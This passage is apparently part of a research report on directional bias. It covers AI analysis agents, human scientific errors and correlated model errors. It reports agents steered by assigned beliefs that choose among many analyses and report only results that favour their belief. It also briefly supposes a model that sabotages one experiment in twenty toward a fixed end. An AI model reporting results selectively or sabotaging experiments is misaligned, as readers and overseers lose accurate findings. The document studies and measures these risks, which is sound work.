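The strong confirmation seekers declared the hypothesis supported more often than the negative personas did, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming data. Auditing narrowed the gap but did not close it. The negative and positive personas differed only modestly, and the p-values they reported were largely indistinguishable from the neutral persona's. Bertran and colleagues conclude that describing a hypothesis as plausible shifts an agent's conclusions only a little, while encouraging the agent to search for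 support can shift them a lot.

### One belief and a hundred analyses

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could produce opposite conclusions. They used four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas, each with a one-paragraph belief, and gave each persona to 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, using the same instruction, and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result.

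Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 models as its finding.

On the immigration question, the average estimates of the two sets of agents differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for welfare per percentage point of immigration. The gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. This comparison depends on the human data, which are disputed. Miao and colleagues also sorted the human teams mainly by whether they believed the hypothesis, which is not quite the same as whether they favoured immigration.

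In a second test, which did not depend on the human teams, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. This removed any real relation to welfare attitudes, but the opposing agents still differed by 0.008. Shuffled data contain chance patterns, and an agent with a hundred attempts can find one that supports its belief.

The agents' findings also looked more certain than those of the human teams. Opposing agents' results differed by an average of 5.7 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader could therefore find two confident reports with opposite conclusions, each produced in about 15 minutes for about $1.68.

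Most of these reports looked sound. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%) after another agent had repaired any faulty statistical tests. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The AI's pass rate does not show that it is a good substitute for human reviewers. It agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). If it also passed 86% of these 40, a reviewer that passed the same share at random would agree with the majority about as often.

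Both sets of reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, with no mention of the other 99. They had to decide whether the analysis was defensible, and it usually was. They could not have told from the summary that an agent had picked that analysis because it suited a belief.

### Why belief alone mattered in one experiment and hardly at all in the other

Miao and colleagues recorded every model the agents fitted. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew over the following rounds as they tried different things, and grew again when each agent chose its final model.

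The agents' notes contain a possible explanation. Two agents with opposing beliefs fitted almost the same simple model and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent opposed to immigration accepted this as a finding. The agent in favour decided that differences between countries were probably distorting the result, and planned further adjustments. Either reaction is reasonable on its own, but an agent that questions its methods only when a result is unwelcome will end up with more welcome results, just as it would if it checked its code in the same selective way.

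The choice of immigration measure strongly affected the results. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country usually found a negative effect, while those that used the number arriving tended to find a positive one. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the number arriving. Across all the choices Miao and colleagues recorded, agents tended to favour options that produced results matching their beliefs.

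The agents in the other experiment had less opportunity to drift in this way.

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models fitted before choosing | up to the agent | 100 |
| Quantity to estimate | fixed in advance | chosen by the agent, except in one variant |
| Belief | stated once | stated once, with a reminder in every round |
| Main measure | verdict on the hypothesis | size of the effect |

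The number of attempts limits how far an agent can shift a result by picking the estimate it likes best. If the estimates were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. Bertran and colleagues told their confirmation seekers to search widely, and those agents' conclusions shifted much more than the conclusions of agents that only held a belief. Miao and colleagues' task already included a search, so a belief was enough to steer it.

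Fixing the quantity in advance cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues also fixed it. The reminders may have contributed. Every round began with an instruction to recall "your perspective on this research question", and the personas included an instruction to trust one's own judgement about which findings were credible. Nobody has tested these features separately. Running the hundred-model version without the reminders would be an easy way to find out how much they matter.

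The last step, choosing which results to report, may be enough by itself to change the conclusion. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for users of the coding agent Codex, describes an experiment in which confirmatory wording raised the share of verdicts in favour of a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analyses and changed only which results it reported.

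### Pooling opposite and shared leanings

Suppose someone averages the estimates reported by Miao and colleagues' immigration agents, and the two beliefs shift those estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each belief then moves an agent's estimate by 0.010, half the gap between the two groups. With equal numbers of each kind of agent, the shifts cancel in the average. If 80% of the agents favour immigration, the net lean is 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2) and the average moves by 0.006. If all of them do, it moves by 0.010, however many agents there are.

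The danger is clearer in the shuffled data, where the right answer is zero. Agents that all shared one belief would settle on an effect of about 0.004 in their preferred direction.

Human fields are seldom perfectly balanced, but even a rough balance removes most of the bias from the average result. The human analyses used by Miao and colleagues include 516 from teams classed as anti-immigration and 381 from teams classed as pro-immigration. The net lean is 0.15, so a simple average of these analyses would shift about 15% as much as it would if every team leaned the same way. Averaging does not remove the disagreement between teams, and anyone who reads only one report still gets the full bias of whoever wrote it.

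### Publishing the whole spread

Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the results of many alternative analyses and the exact prompts. The spread of those results can be much wider than the uncertainty reported in any single analysis. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review, from agents with positive, negative and neutral personas. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, while the 95% interval from a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average.

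Publishing the full spread of results is a good defence against someone who picks one convenient result, but readers should not assume the most common result is correct. About 71% of the 4,392 analyses found a negative effect, and that share would change if the agents preferred a different measure of immigration. Someone who wanted to mislead could also generate the entire spread with one-sided prompts, which is a good reason to publish the prompts and have someone else repeat the analyses.

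Researchers can narrow the spread of estimates by settling more of their choices before they see results. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented methods of one human team from the referee project, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's figure. The plan has to be detailed, though. When Miao and colleagues fixed only the measures of immigration and welfare, a gap remained between agents with opposing leanings.

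### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. Agents first generate a large set of acceptable analyses of the same data. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses show an effect at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.03. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be across repeated samples of data analyzed with the same method, while the m-value measures how unusual it is across acceptable methods applied to the same data. If researchers chose at random from the acceptable analyses, about 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

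Among 897 human analyses of the immigration question, 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, two differences between the sets could also produce unusual human results without any selection. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and the reviewers had removed faulty analyses from the agents' set, but apparently nobody screened the human ones in the same way.

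The m-value does not show whether a result is correct. A correct result can have a low m-value, because the best analysis may be one that few agents think of. If every agent uses a faulty scoring script, the reported result will fall in the middle of a biased spread and have a high m-value. Miao and colleagues repeated the calculation with agents from a different developer and got very similar rankings of the human analyses. This suggests that the m-value is stable, but the rankings would also agree if both sets of agents missed the same problem.

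The two-sided m-value also ignores direction, which is a drawback for a research program. A result has an m-value of 0.6 whether it is higher or lower than 70% of the alternatives. If all 400 filter studies reported results at the 70th percentile, none would look suspicious, but the pooled estimate would be too high. An auditor could catch this by recording whether each reported result falls above or below the median of its own alternatives. All 400 would fall above it, compared with about 200 if the analysts had no lean.

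This check should be affordable. The set of analyses for the immigration question cost about $100, so at that price an auditor could examine 100 studies for about $10,000. A sample of 100 studies would almost always be enough to detect an imbalance in which 70% of reports fall on one side.

### What assigned beliefs cannot reveal

Bertran and colleagues chose their agents' leanings, as did Miao and colleagues. Their experiments therefore show how an assigned leaning affects an analysis, but not which leanings models have when nobody assigns one. Models learn in training to follow instructions, including those that assign a leaning, so the results are better evidence of what a user could get an agent to do than of what it would do unprompted.

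The gap between two personas' estimates also does not measure a model's own leaning. Suppose a model overestimates the effect of immigration by b regardless of its persona. The pro-immigration agents' estimates would be off by b + 0.010 and the anti-immigration agents' by b − 0.010, so the gap would be 0.020 for any value of b.

Neutral agents working on shuffled data would provide a better test. Over many shuffles, the chance patterns should average out, and any consistent departure from zero would come from the model. Miao and colleagues ran neutral agents, but on the real data, where nobody knows the right answer.

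## Which way errors have pointed in human research

Unlike the AI analysts in the experiments, the researchers who produced the existing scientific literature were not assigned leanings, so their mistakes can show whether ordinary errors are random or tend to go in one direction. A careful second look is enough to find a mistake, but finding its direction also requires a correct value to compare it with, which most surveys of error lacked.

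### Misrecorded data and misreported statistics

*How often are our numbers wrong?* (1978), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, is one of the few counts of errors that recorded their direction. It combined about twenty studies in which someone had checked observers' records for mistakes. About 1% of the observations were wrong, and about two-thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. That is a directional consistency of 0.67, or a net lean of one-third.

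The directional bias did little harm because the errors were so rare. If each wrong entry is off by one standard deviation, the average shifts by 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.003 standard deviations. A typical effect in behavioural research is more than a hundred times larger. The count may also be unrepresentative. In *People studying people*, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) say that such a count covers a small set of experiments that happened to be at hand, and they make no claims about other research.

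Errors of observation can do far more harm when every observer relies on the same doubtful judgement. Rosnow and Rosenthal retell the story of N rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist Blondlot believed he had discovered in the early twentieth century. Many scientists reported seeing the rays' faint effects by eye, though others could not. Blondlot gave a demonstration in a darkened room, where his assistant called out readings as a prism supposedly bent the rays. The physicist R. W. Wood had secretly removed the prism and was holding it when the lights came on. Repeated sightings had added to the apparent evidence for N rays, but because Wood had removed the prism, he knew what the right reading should be.

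Later surveys checked whether published statistics agreed with one another. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a mismatch reveals a mistake. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts, in a study quoted in the blog post *More bad news* (2011), found mistakes in around 18% of results. In around 15% of articles, recalculation changed at least one result from significant to non-significant, or the reverse. They say that these errors were "often in line with researchers' expectations". When they asked for the raw data behind articles with errors, only 24% of authors supplied it.

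Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, automated the check and applied it to 258,105 p-values from eight journals. Half of the articles with readable results contained at least one mismatch between the reported and recalculated p-values. About one in eight contained a gross mismatch, in which the two values fell on opposite sides of the 5% line. Gross mismatches affected 1.56% of results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. The rate was higher among significant results in seven of the journals and equal in the eighth. Nuijten and colleagues calculate that 76.6% of the reported p-values were significant, compared with 74.4% of the recalculated ones.

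Their figures imply that about 86% of the gross mismatches involved results reported as significant. But about 79% of all the results were reported as significant, so we would expect about 79% of the mismatches to involve them even if mistakes occurred at random. Only the difference between 79% and 86% is evidence of directional bias.

A mismatch also doesn't show which number is wrong. If an author types a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, the p-value in the article is correct and the recalculated one is not. Nuijten and colleagues didn't know which results the researchers had hoped for either, and researchers sometimes hope for a non-significant one. Nuijten's team suggests three possible causes of the excess: some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, some may fail to double-check results they expected, and journals may more readily publish results wrongly reported as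 significant than results wrongly reported as non-significant.

Other surveys differ widely on how common these mistakes are. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* (2014) found a gross error in 20.5% of articles. *The Search for Significance* (2015) found no mistakes in 79% of 5,218 papers in experimental psychology, but it could recalculate only about five results per paper. It also found signs that researchers slanted how they presented correct numbers, such as by choosing between one-sided and two-sided tests to suit the result.

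### Coding errors and re-analysis

Checking whether reported numbers agree cannot reveal a mistake in the code that produced them. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, organised teams to rerun and test 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals. Using the original data and code, the teams fully reproduced more than 85% of the results they examined. But code can reproduce a published figure exactly and still be wrong, and the teams found coding errors in 26 of the papers. Some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable.

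Brodeur and colleagues classify these errors by the part of the analysis they affected. For example, ten papers had errors in the control variables and eight had errors in the sample. This classification does not show which way the errors moved the results. Even if the teams had recorded a direction for each paper, 26 papers would barely be enough to detect a directional consistency of 0.70.

The teams measured direction by reanalysing the papers with different control variables, samples or methods, and comparing 5,511 of the new estimates with the originals. If the original researchers had consistently chosen analyses that exaggerated their effects, most of the new estimates should have been smaller. Only 52% were, and the median new estimate was 98% of the original. The new results looked less certain, since the average test statistic fell to 77% of its original size. Most of that fall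 probably came from wider margins of error, because the typical effect hardly shrank.

However, these re-analyses are not a measure of the truth, because nearly all of them used the original data and so inherited any luck or selection that had made the original result large. Of the few that used new data, 87% found a significant effect in the same direction, but only 15 of the replication reports included any new data.

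### Published averages and large replications

Preregistered replications offer a better comparison because researchers collect new data and report the result whatever it is. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) examines 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis, which pools the published studies, and a large replication at many laboratories.

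The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects. On average, the meta-analytic estimate was almost three times as large. It was larger for at least 13 of the effects, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if errors were equally likely in either direction. Pooling many studies of the same effect did not remove the exaggeration, and neither did three statistical methods designed to correct for it.

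Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, accept that the gap is real but dispute what it means. They found that effects with larger estimates in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The line that best fits the 15 pairs is

replication estimate = −0.18 + 0.80 × estimate from the meta-analysis

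A published average of 0.40 standard deviations therefore predicts a replication result of 0.14. The literature would mislead readers about how large an effect is, but would still help them judge which of two effects is larger.

Lewis and colleagues also doubt that publication bias is the whole explanation. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses on the most pessimistic assumption, that every significant result in the expected direction had been published only because it was significant. They discarded those results and pooled the rest. This reduced the average estimate from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in 62% of cases the new estimate was still larger than the replication's. The test assumes that researchers select only on significance and direction. If researchers had also inflated some weaker results without making them significant, the remaining results would be too high as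 well.

Alternatively, the replications' estimates could be too low. Laboratories in a joint project usually share one set of materials, which may not suit every population. One of the original experiments asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the outgroup, although the sites were in nine countries and prejudice against Muslims probably varies among them. In a separate replication on category learning, Lewis and a colleague first found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After they removed several small differences in method, the effect rose to 0.71.

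If this happens often, the true effects lie somewhere between the two sets of estimates, and the published estimates exceed them by less than a factor of three. It is still hard to explain the whole gap this way, because the final attempt in Lewis's own example produced less than half the original effect.

### Who pays for a drug trial

Medical researchers have a good idea which result a sponsor would prefer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by drug and device companies with other trials. The sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

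Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most measures and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But these checks miss some ways of influencing a result. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It can also fund researchers whose methods already favour its products, as in the models of industry influence.

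The main objection is that companies may pay for trials of better drugs. A company has good reason to drop a drug that looks unpromising, so its later trials should succeed more often even if every result is accurate. Comparing sponsored trials with other trials cannot distinguish this selection of drugs from bias.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Companies' careful choice of which drugs to test cannot explain this, because the same drug tended to do better when its own maker paid for the trial than when a rival did.

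If two rivals paid for equal numbers of these trials, the biases would partly cancel in a pooled comparison of their drugs. They would not cancel in trials against a placebo, because every company wants its own drug to beat the placebo. Pooling those trials would make antipsychotics look more effective than they are.

Turner and colleagues (2008) measured directional bias in the reporting of placebo-controlled antidepressant trials in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. American companies must register trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use them to win approval for a drug, so the agency also has results that never reach a journal. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. Most of the other 36 trials were not published, and 11 were published as if they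 were positive.

The published effects were 32% larger overall than those in the FDA's records. They were larger for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the disappointing trials or journals had rejected them, but either would inflate the pooled estimate in the same way.

### The speed of light

Physicists who measure constants have no sponsor with a stake in the result, and they usually state how uncertain each measurement is. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones. They found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty, much as people in psychological experiments are overconfident in their estimates.

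Four measurements of the speed of light published between 1928 and 1941 were all too low. They gave 299,778, 299,774, 299,768 and 299,776 kilometres per second, which agree closely and average 299,774. The value physicists now use is 299,792.458, so the errors were between 14 and 25 kilometres per second. Albert Michelson's 1926 figure of 299,796 was much closer.

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The true value is about 299,792 km/s, so his error was about four times his stated uncertainty. Physicists of the time often gave a "probable error", a range that should contain the truth half the time. Even if Birge's uncertainty was a probable error, his estimate was about 2.8 standard deviations too low, and an error that large should happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts.

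Three of the four low measurements of the speed of light used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop a beam of light into pulses, so their errors may have had a common source. The physicists may also have looked for faults in their equipment only until their results agreed with earlier ones. The figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Louis Essen settled the value in the late 1940s by a different method, measuring how microwaves resonate in a metal cylinder, and obtained about 299,792 km/s.

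Henrion and Fischhoff's main finding is about the size of errors and is not evidence of a general directional bias. Physicists who overlook a source of error will state uncertainties that are too small, even if the overlooked errors push some constants up and others down. A directional bias appears only when several measurements of the same constant err in the same direction, as they did here.

### Two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

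The direction of an error is easiest to establish when there is an official count. In early 2021, surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected records of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the two.

| Survey | Approximate sample | Error in May 2021 |
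|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | much smaller |

A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. One might expect an error of 17 points from a random sample of about nine people. In Meng's identity, the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the Facebook survey was only about 0.01.

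The smallest survey did best because its organisers selected respondents more carefully. They recruited people by post from a list of addresses and provided internet access to those who had none.

The two large surveys could not correct each other because both included too many vaccinated people. Weighting the answers did not fix this. The Facebook survey's weights did not adjust for education or race, but the Census survey's weights adjusted for both and its estimate was still 14 points too high. An analyst who saw only these two surveys might have taken their rough agreement as confirmation.

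The CDC's count also contains errors, because states reported late and sometimes misclassified doses. Bradley and colleagues therefore allowed for that count to be wrong by 5%. The Facebook survey's error would then be between 14 and 20 points, so its direction is not in doubt.

Statisticians who worked on the Facebook survey raised a different objection, that they had designed it mainly to track changes over time and differences between places, and that it could do so even if its overall level was wrong. This is a fair defence if the bias is constant, because it then cancels when one week's figure is subtracted from another's. But the error grew during the spring as vaccination spread, so the survey also overstated how quickly the vaccinated share was rising.

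### The mistakes in a study of government debt

An official count shows the total error but not what caused it. To find the direction of each mistake, someone has to correct each one separately and recalculate. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, was able to do this for one of the most influential economics papers of its time after its authors sent him their spreadsheet.

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when government debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2014) used all the available data, gave each year equal weight, and found that these economies grew by an average of 2.2% a year.

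They identified three main reasons for the difference. A spreadsheet formula left out five countries, three of which had years of high debt. The calculation also omitted some early years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Reinhart and Rogoff then averaged each country's high-debt years and gave every country equal weight, regardless of how many such years it had.

| Calculation | Average growth with high debt | Change |
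|---|---|---|
| All data, each year weighted equally | 2.2% | |
| With the spreadsheet error only | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| With the omitted years only | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% | −0.3 |
| With omitted years and equal country weights | 0.3% | −1.9 |
| With all three | 0.0% | −2.2 |

A small copying error accounts for the remaining 0.1 points. All four changes lowered the estimate, but the three main ones lowered it far more together than their separate effects would suggest, mainly because of New Zealand. Its economy grew by an average of 2.6% over its five years of high debt, but the omissions left only 1951, when it shrank by 7.6%. That one year would have had little influence if every year counted equally, but each country had equal weight, so it counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. The spreadsheet error gave it still more influence by leaving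 only seven countries in the average.

Three errors that each shift an estimate by 0.3 points would together shift it by 0.9 points if their effects simply added up. These three shifted it by 2.2 points, so the arithmetic for independent errors would have understated the harm here.

Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error but denied leaving out data selectively. They said they were still assembling and checking the early figures for New Zealand when they wrote the paper. They also defended their weighting, which prevents a country with a long period of debt from dominating the average. There is a reasonable case for either method, so this choice may not be an error. They added that the corrected figures still show slower growth at high levels of debt. In Herndon and colleagues' calculation, growth averaged 3.2% when debt was between 60% and 90% of national income, and 2.2%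 when it was higher.

The shared direction of these mistakes is weak evidence that the authors worked in a slanted way. Three unrelated mistakes would all point the same way a quarter of the time. Errors are also more likely to become famous when they point the same way. If these had cancelled out, the paper would have reported ordinary growth, attracted less attention and perhaps never have led anyone to ask for the spreadsheet.

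### Morton's skulls

Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician who died in 1851, collected hundreds of human skulls and measured their volume. He believed that races differed in mental ability, and he ranked them by average skull size. At first he measured the skulls by filling them with seed, but he later switched to lead shot, which gave more consistent results.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Morton's Ranking of Races by Cranial Capacity* (1978) that Morton's seed measurements were racially biased. When Morton changed from seed to shot, the average volume rose by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls, 2.2 for Native American skulls and 1.8 for Caucasian skulls. Loosely packed seed would make the measurements too low, but carelessness alone should affect all groups about equally. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed less tightly in African skulls.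 He also accused Morton of choosing which skulls to include in ways that favoured his ranking. Gould worked from Morton's published figures and did not measure any skulls himself.

In *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011), the anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues reported remeasuring 308 of the skulls. They found that only about 2% of Morton's figures were seriously wrong and that those errors did not favour his racial ranking. They concluded that his data were generally reliable and that Gould's analysis was the better example of bias.

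But they had compared their measurements with Morton's shot measurements, which Gould also considered sound. Weisberg and Paul (2016) pointed out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that this comparison could not test Gould's claim about the seed measurements. Other critics argued that neither side's averages meant much, because Morton's collection was not a representative sample of any population.

Mitchell found Morton's handwritten seed measurements of individual skulls, which made a more direct test possible. A group's average can change because the measurements change or because different skulls are included, but comparing two measurements of the same skull isolates changes in measurement. In *The fault in his seeds* (2018), Mitchell concluded that the records do not support Gould's charge that Morton's data collection was biased.

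Mitchell did find bias in Morton's interpretation of the data. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann measured skulls from different races at about the same time as Morton and obtained similar figures. Tiedemann used his to argue for racial equality and the abolition of slavery, while Morton used his to defend a racial hierarchy.

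## Whether AI models repeat and share their mistakes

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question a hundred times, or ask a hundred models once, and see which mistakes recur. They can't have Morton measure his skulls a hundred times. Mistakes that change from run to run will mostly average out, but those that recur, or that other models share, will not.

### One model, many runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes between runs. For each question they split the error into bias, measured from the model's average answer, and variance between runs. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

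error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer on every run, and 1 if its answers vary between runs but are right on average.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random seed. On the knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. All of these date from 2025 and are much less capable than current models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt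 passed and compared that record with one in which every test passed.

Their firmest finding is that, on every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also split each question's runs at their median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. This does not prove that length causes the incoherence, because a model may reason for longer once it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

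The results on model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

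The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If the same were true of research agents, most of their errors would average out.

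### How much harm a small share of bias can do

Critics objected that a share of the error does not measure its size. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. Averaging 100 runs reduces the variance to 0.0009 and leaves a total error of 0.0109, of which 92% is bias. A model with a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009 also has an error-incoherence of 90%, but its bias is 0.01 instead of 0.1. In the filter example, a shift of 0.04 changes the decision, so an upward bias of 0.1 in every study would lead to the release of a bad filter, but an upward bias of 0.01 would not.

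Error-incoherence has an exact relation to directional consistency when all errors are the same size. If each study errs by s, and errs upwards with probability p, the squared bias is s²(2p − 1)² and the total squared error is s². Therefore

error-incoherence = 1 − (2p − 1)²

| Directional consistency (p) | Net lean | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 84% |
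| 0.80 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0% |

The decision about the filter changes at p = 0.70, where variance still makes up 84% of the error. A research program can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when most of the error in every study is variance.

Rare errors also score as incoherent, even if they are all alike. If a model is right in 95% of runs and errs by the same amount in the same direction in the other 5%, its error-incoherence is 95%. This matters for sabotage, because a model that spoiled one experiment in twenty, always to the same end, would score as highly incoherent. However, it would shift the average result by only a twentieth of the size of each error.

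The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for advanced AI, but they defended the measure itself. They argued that if a very capable model's remaining error were nearly all variance, any bad behaviour would be unlikely to stay consistent across runs or over time, and so would be less dangerous. They also argued that AI developers work hard to reduce total error but do little to influence how it divides into bias and variance. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between capability and error-incoherence inconsistent, and stress that they are measuring what errors look like, not how often they occur.

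Their defence works when comparing two models with the same total error. It is less reassuring for a large research program, where the variance averages out but the bias remains.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that when a model gives a single answer on each run, the "average" answer in *The Hot Mess of AI* is almost entirely the most common one. If a share m of runs gives the most common answer and a share c gives the correct one, error-incoherence is approximately (1 − m)/(1 − c). When the most common answer is correct, m equals c and the score is 1, no matter how rarely the model errs.

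If a model gives the correct answer in 70 runs out of 100 and the same wrong answer in the other 30, it scores 1 for incoherence, although its mistakes are identical. That score is reasonable if the answers are combined by majority vote, since the vote will be right. But if the answers are numbers and are averaged, the average will be off by 30% of the mistake. On the original measure, the largest Qwen3 model was more incoherent than the smallest, but four alternative measures all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The objection applies less to Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models, which gave a probability for each option instead of a single answer.

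All these measurements need a known target, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot directly detect an aim that a model pursues only in work where nobody knows the answer.

### Thirty copies estimating the same quantity

On some tasks, models repeat their mistakes far more than one would expect from *The Hot Mess of AI*. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times the true value has an error of +1.

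The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7% for the typical model. If each copy had been equally likely to err in either direction on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

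The copies had not communicated when they gave these answers. Each model tended to misjudge a given quantity in the same way every time. Variance between runs made up no more than about 9% of the typical model's squared error, so its error-incoherence would be very low. These results probably differ from the earlier ones because the task involved fairly short estimates and most of the models were small. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

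Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, disagreement within the teams had fallen by 93%, but the error the copies shared had hardly changed. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well. Someone who saw only the final answers might trust them more because they agreed closely, although the scattered first estimates were almost as accurate.

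### Different models with the same wrong answer

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them can help avoid repeated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how models had answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One leaderboard had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. The other leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, random choice would have produced 13% agreement, but they agreed 42% of the time.

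Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed somewhat more often. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 percentage points and a shared design about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The questions may explain part of this, because the ones accurate models get wrong are mostly hard, and a hard question may have one tempting wrong answer or a mistake in its answer key.

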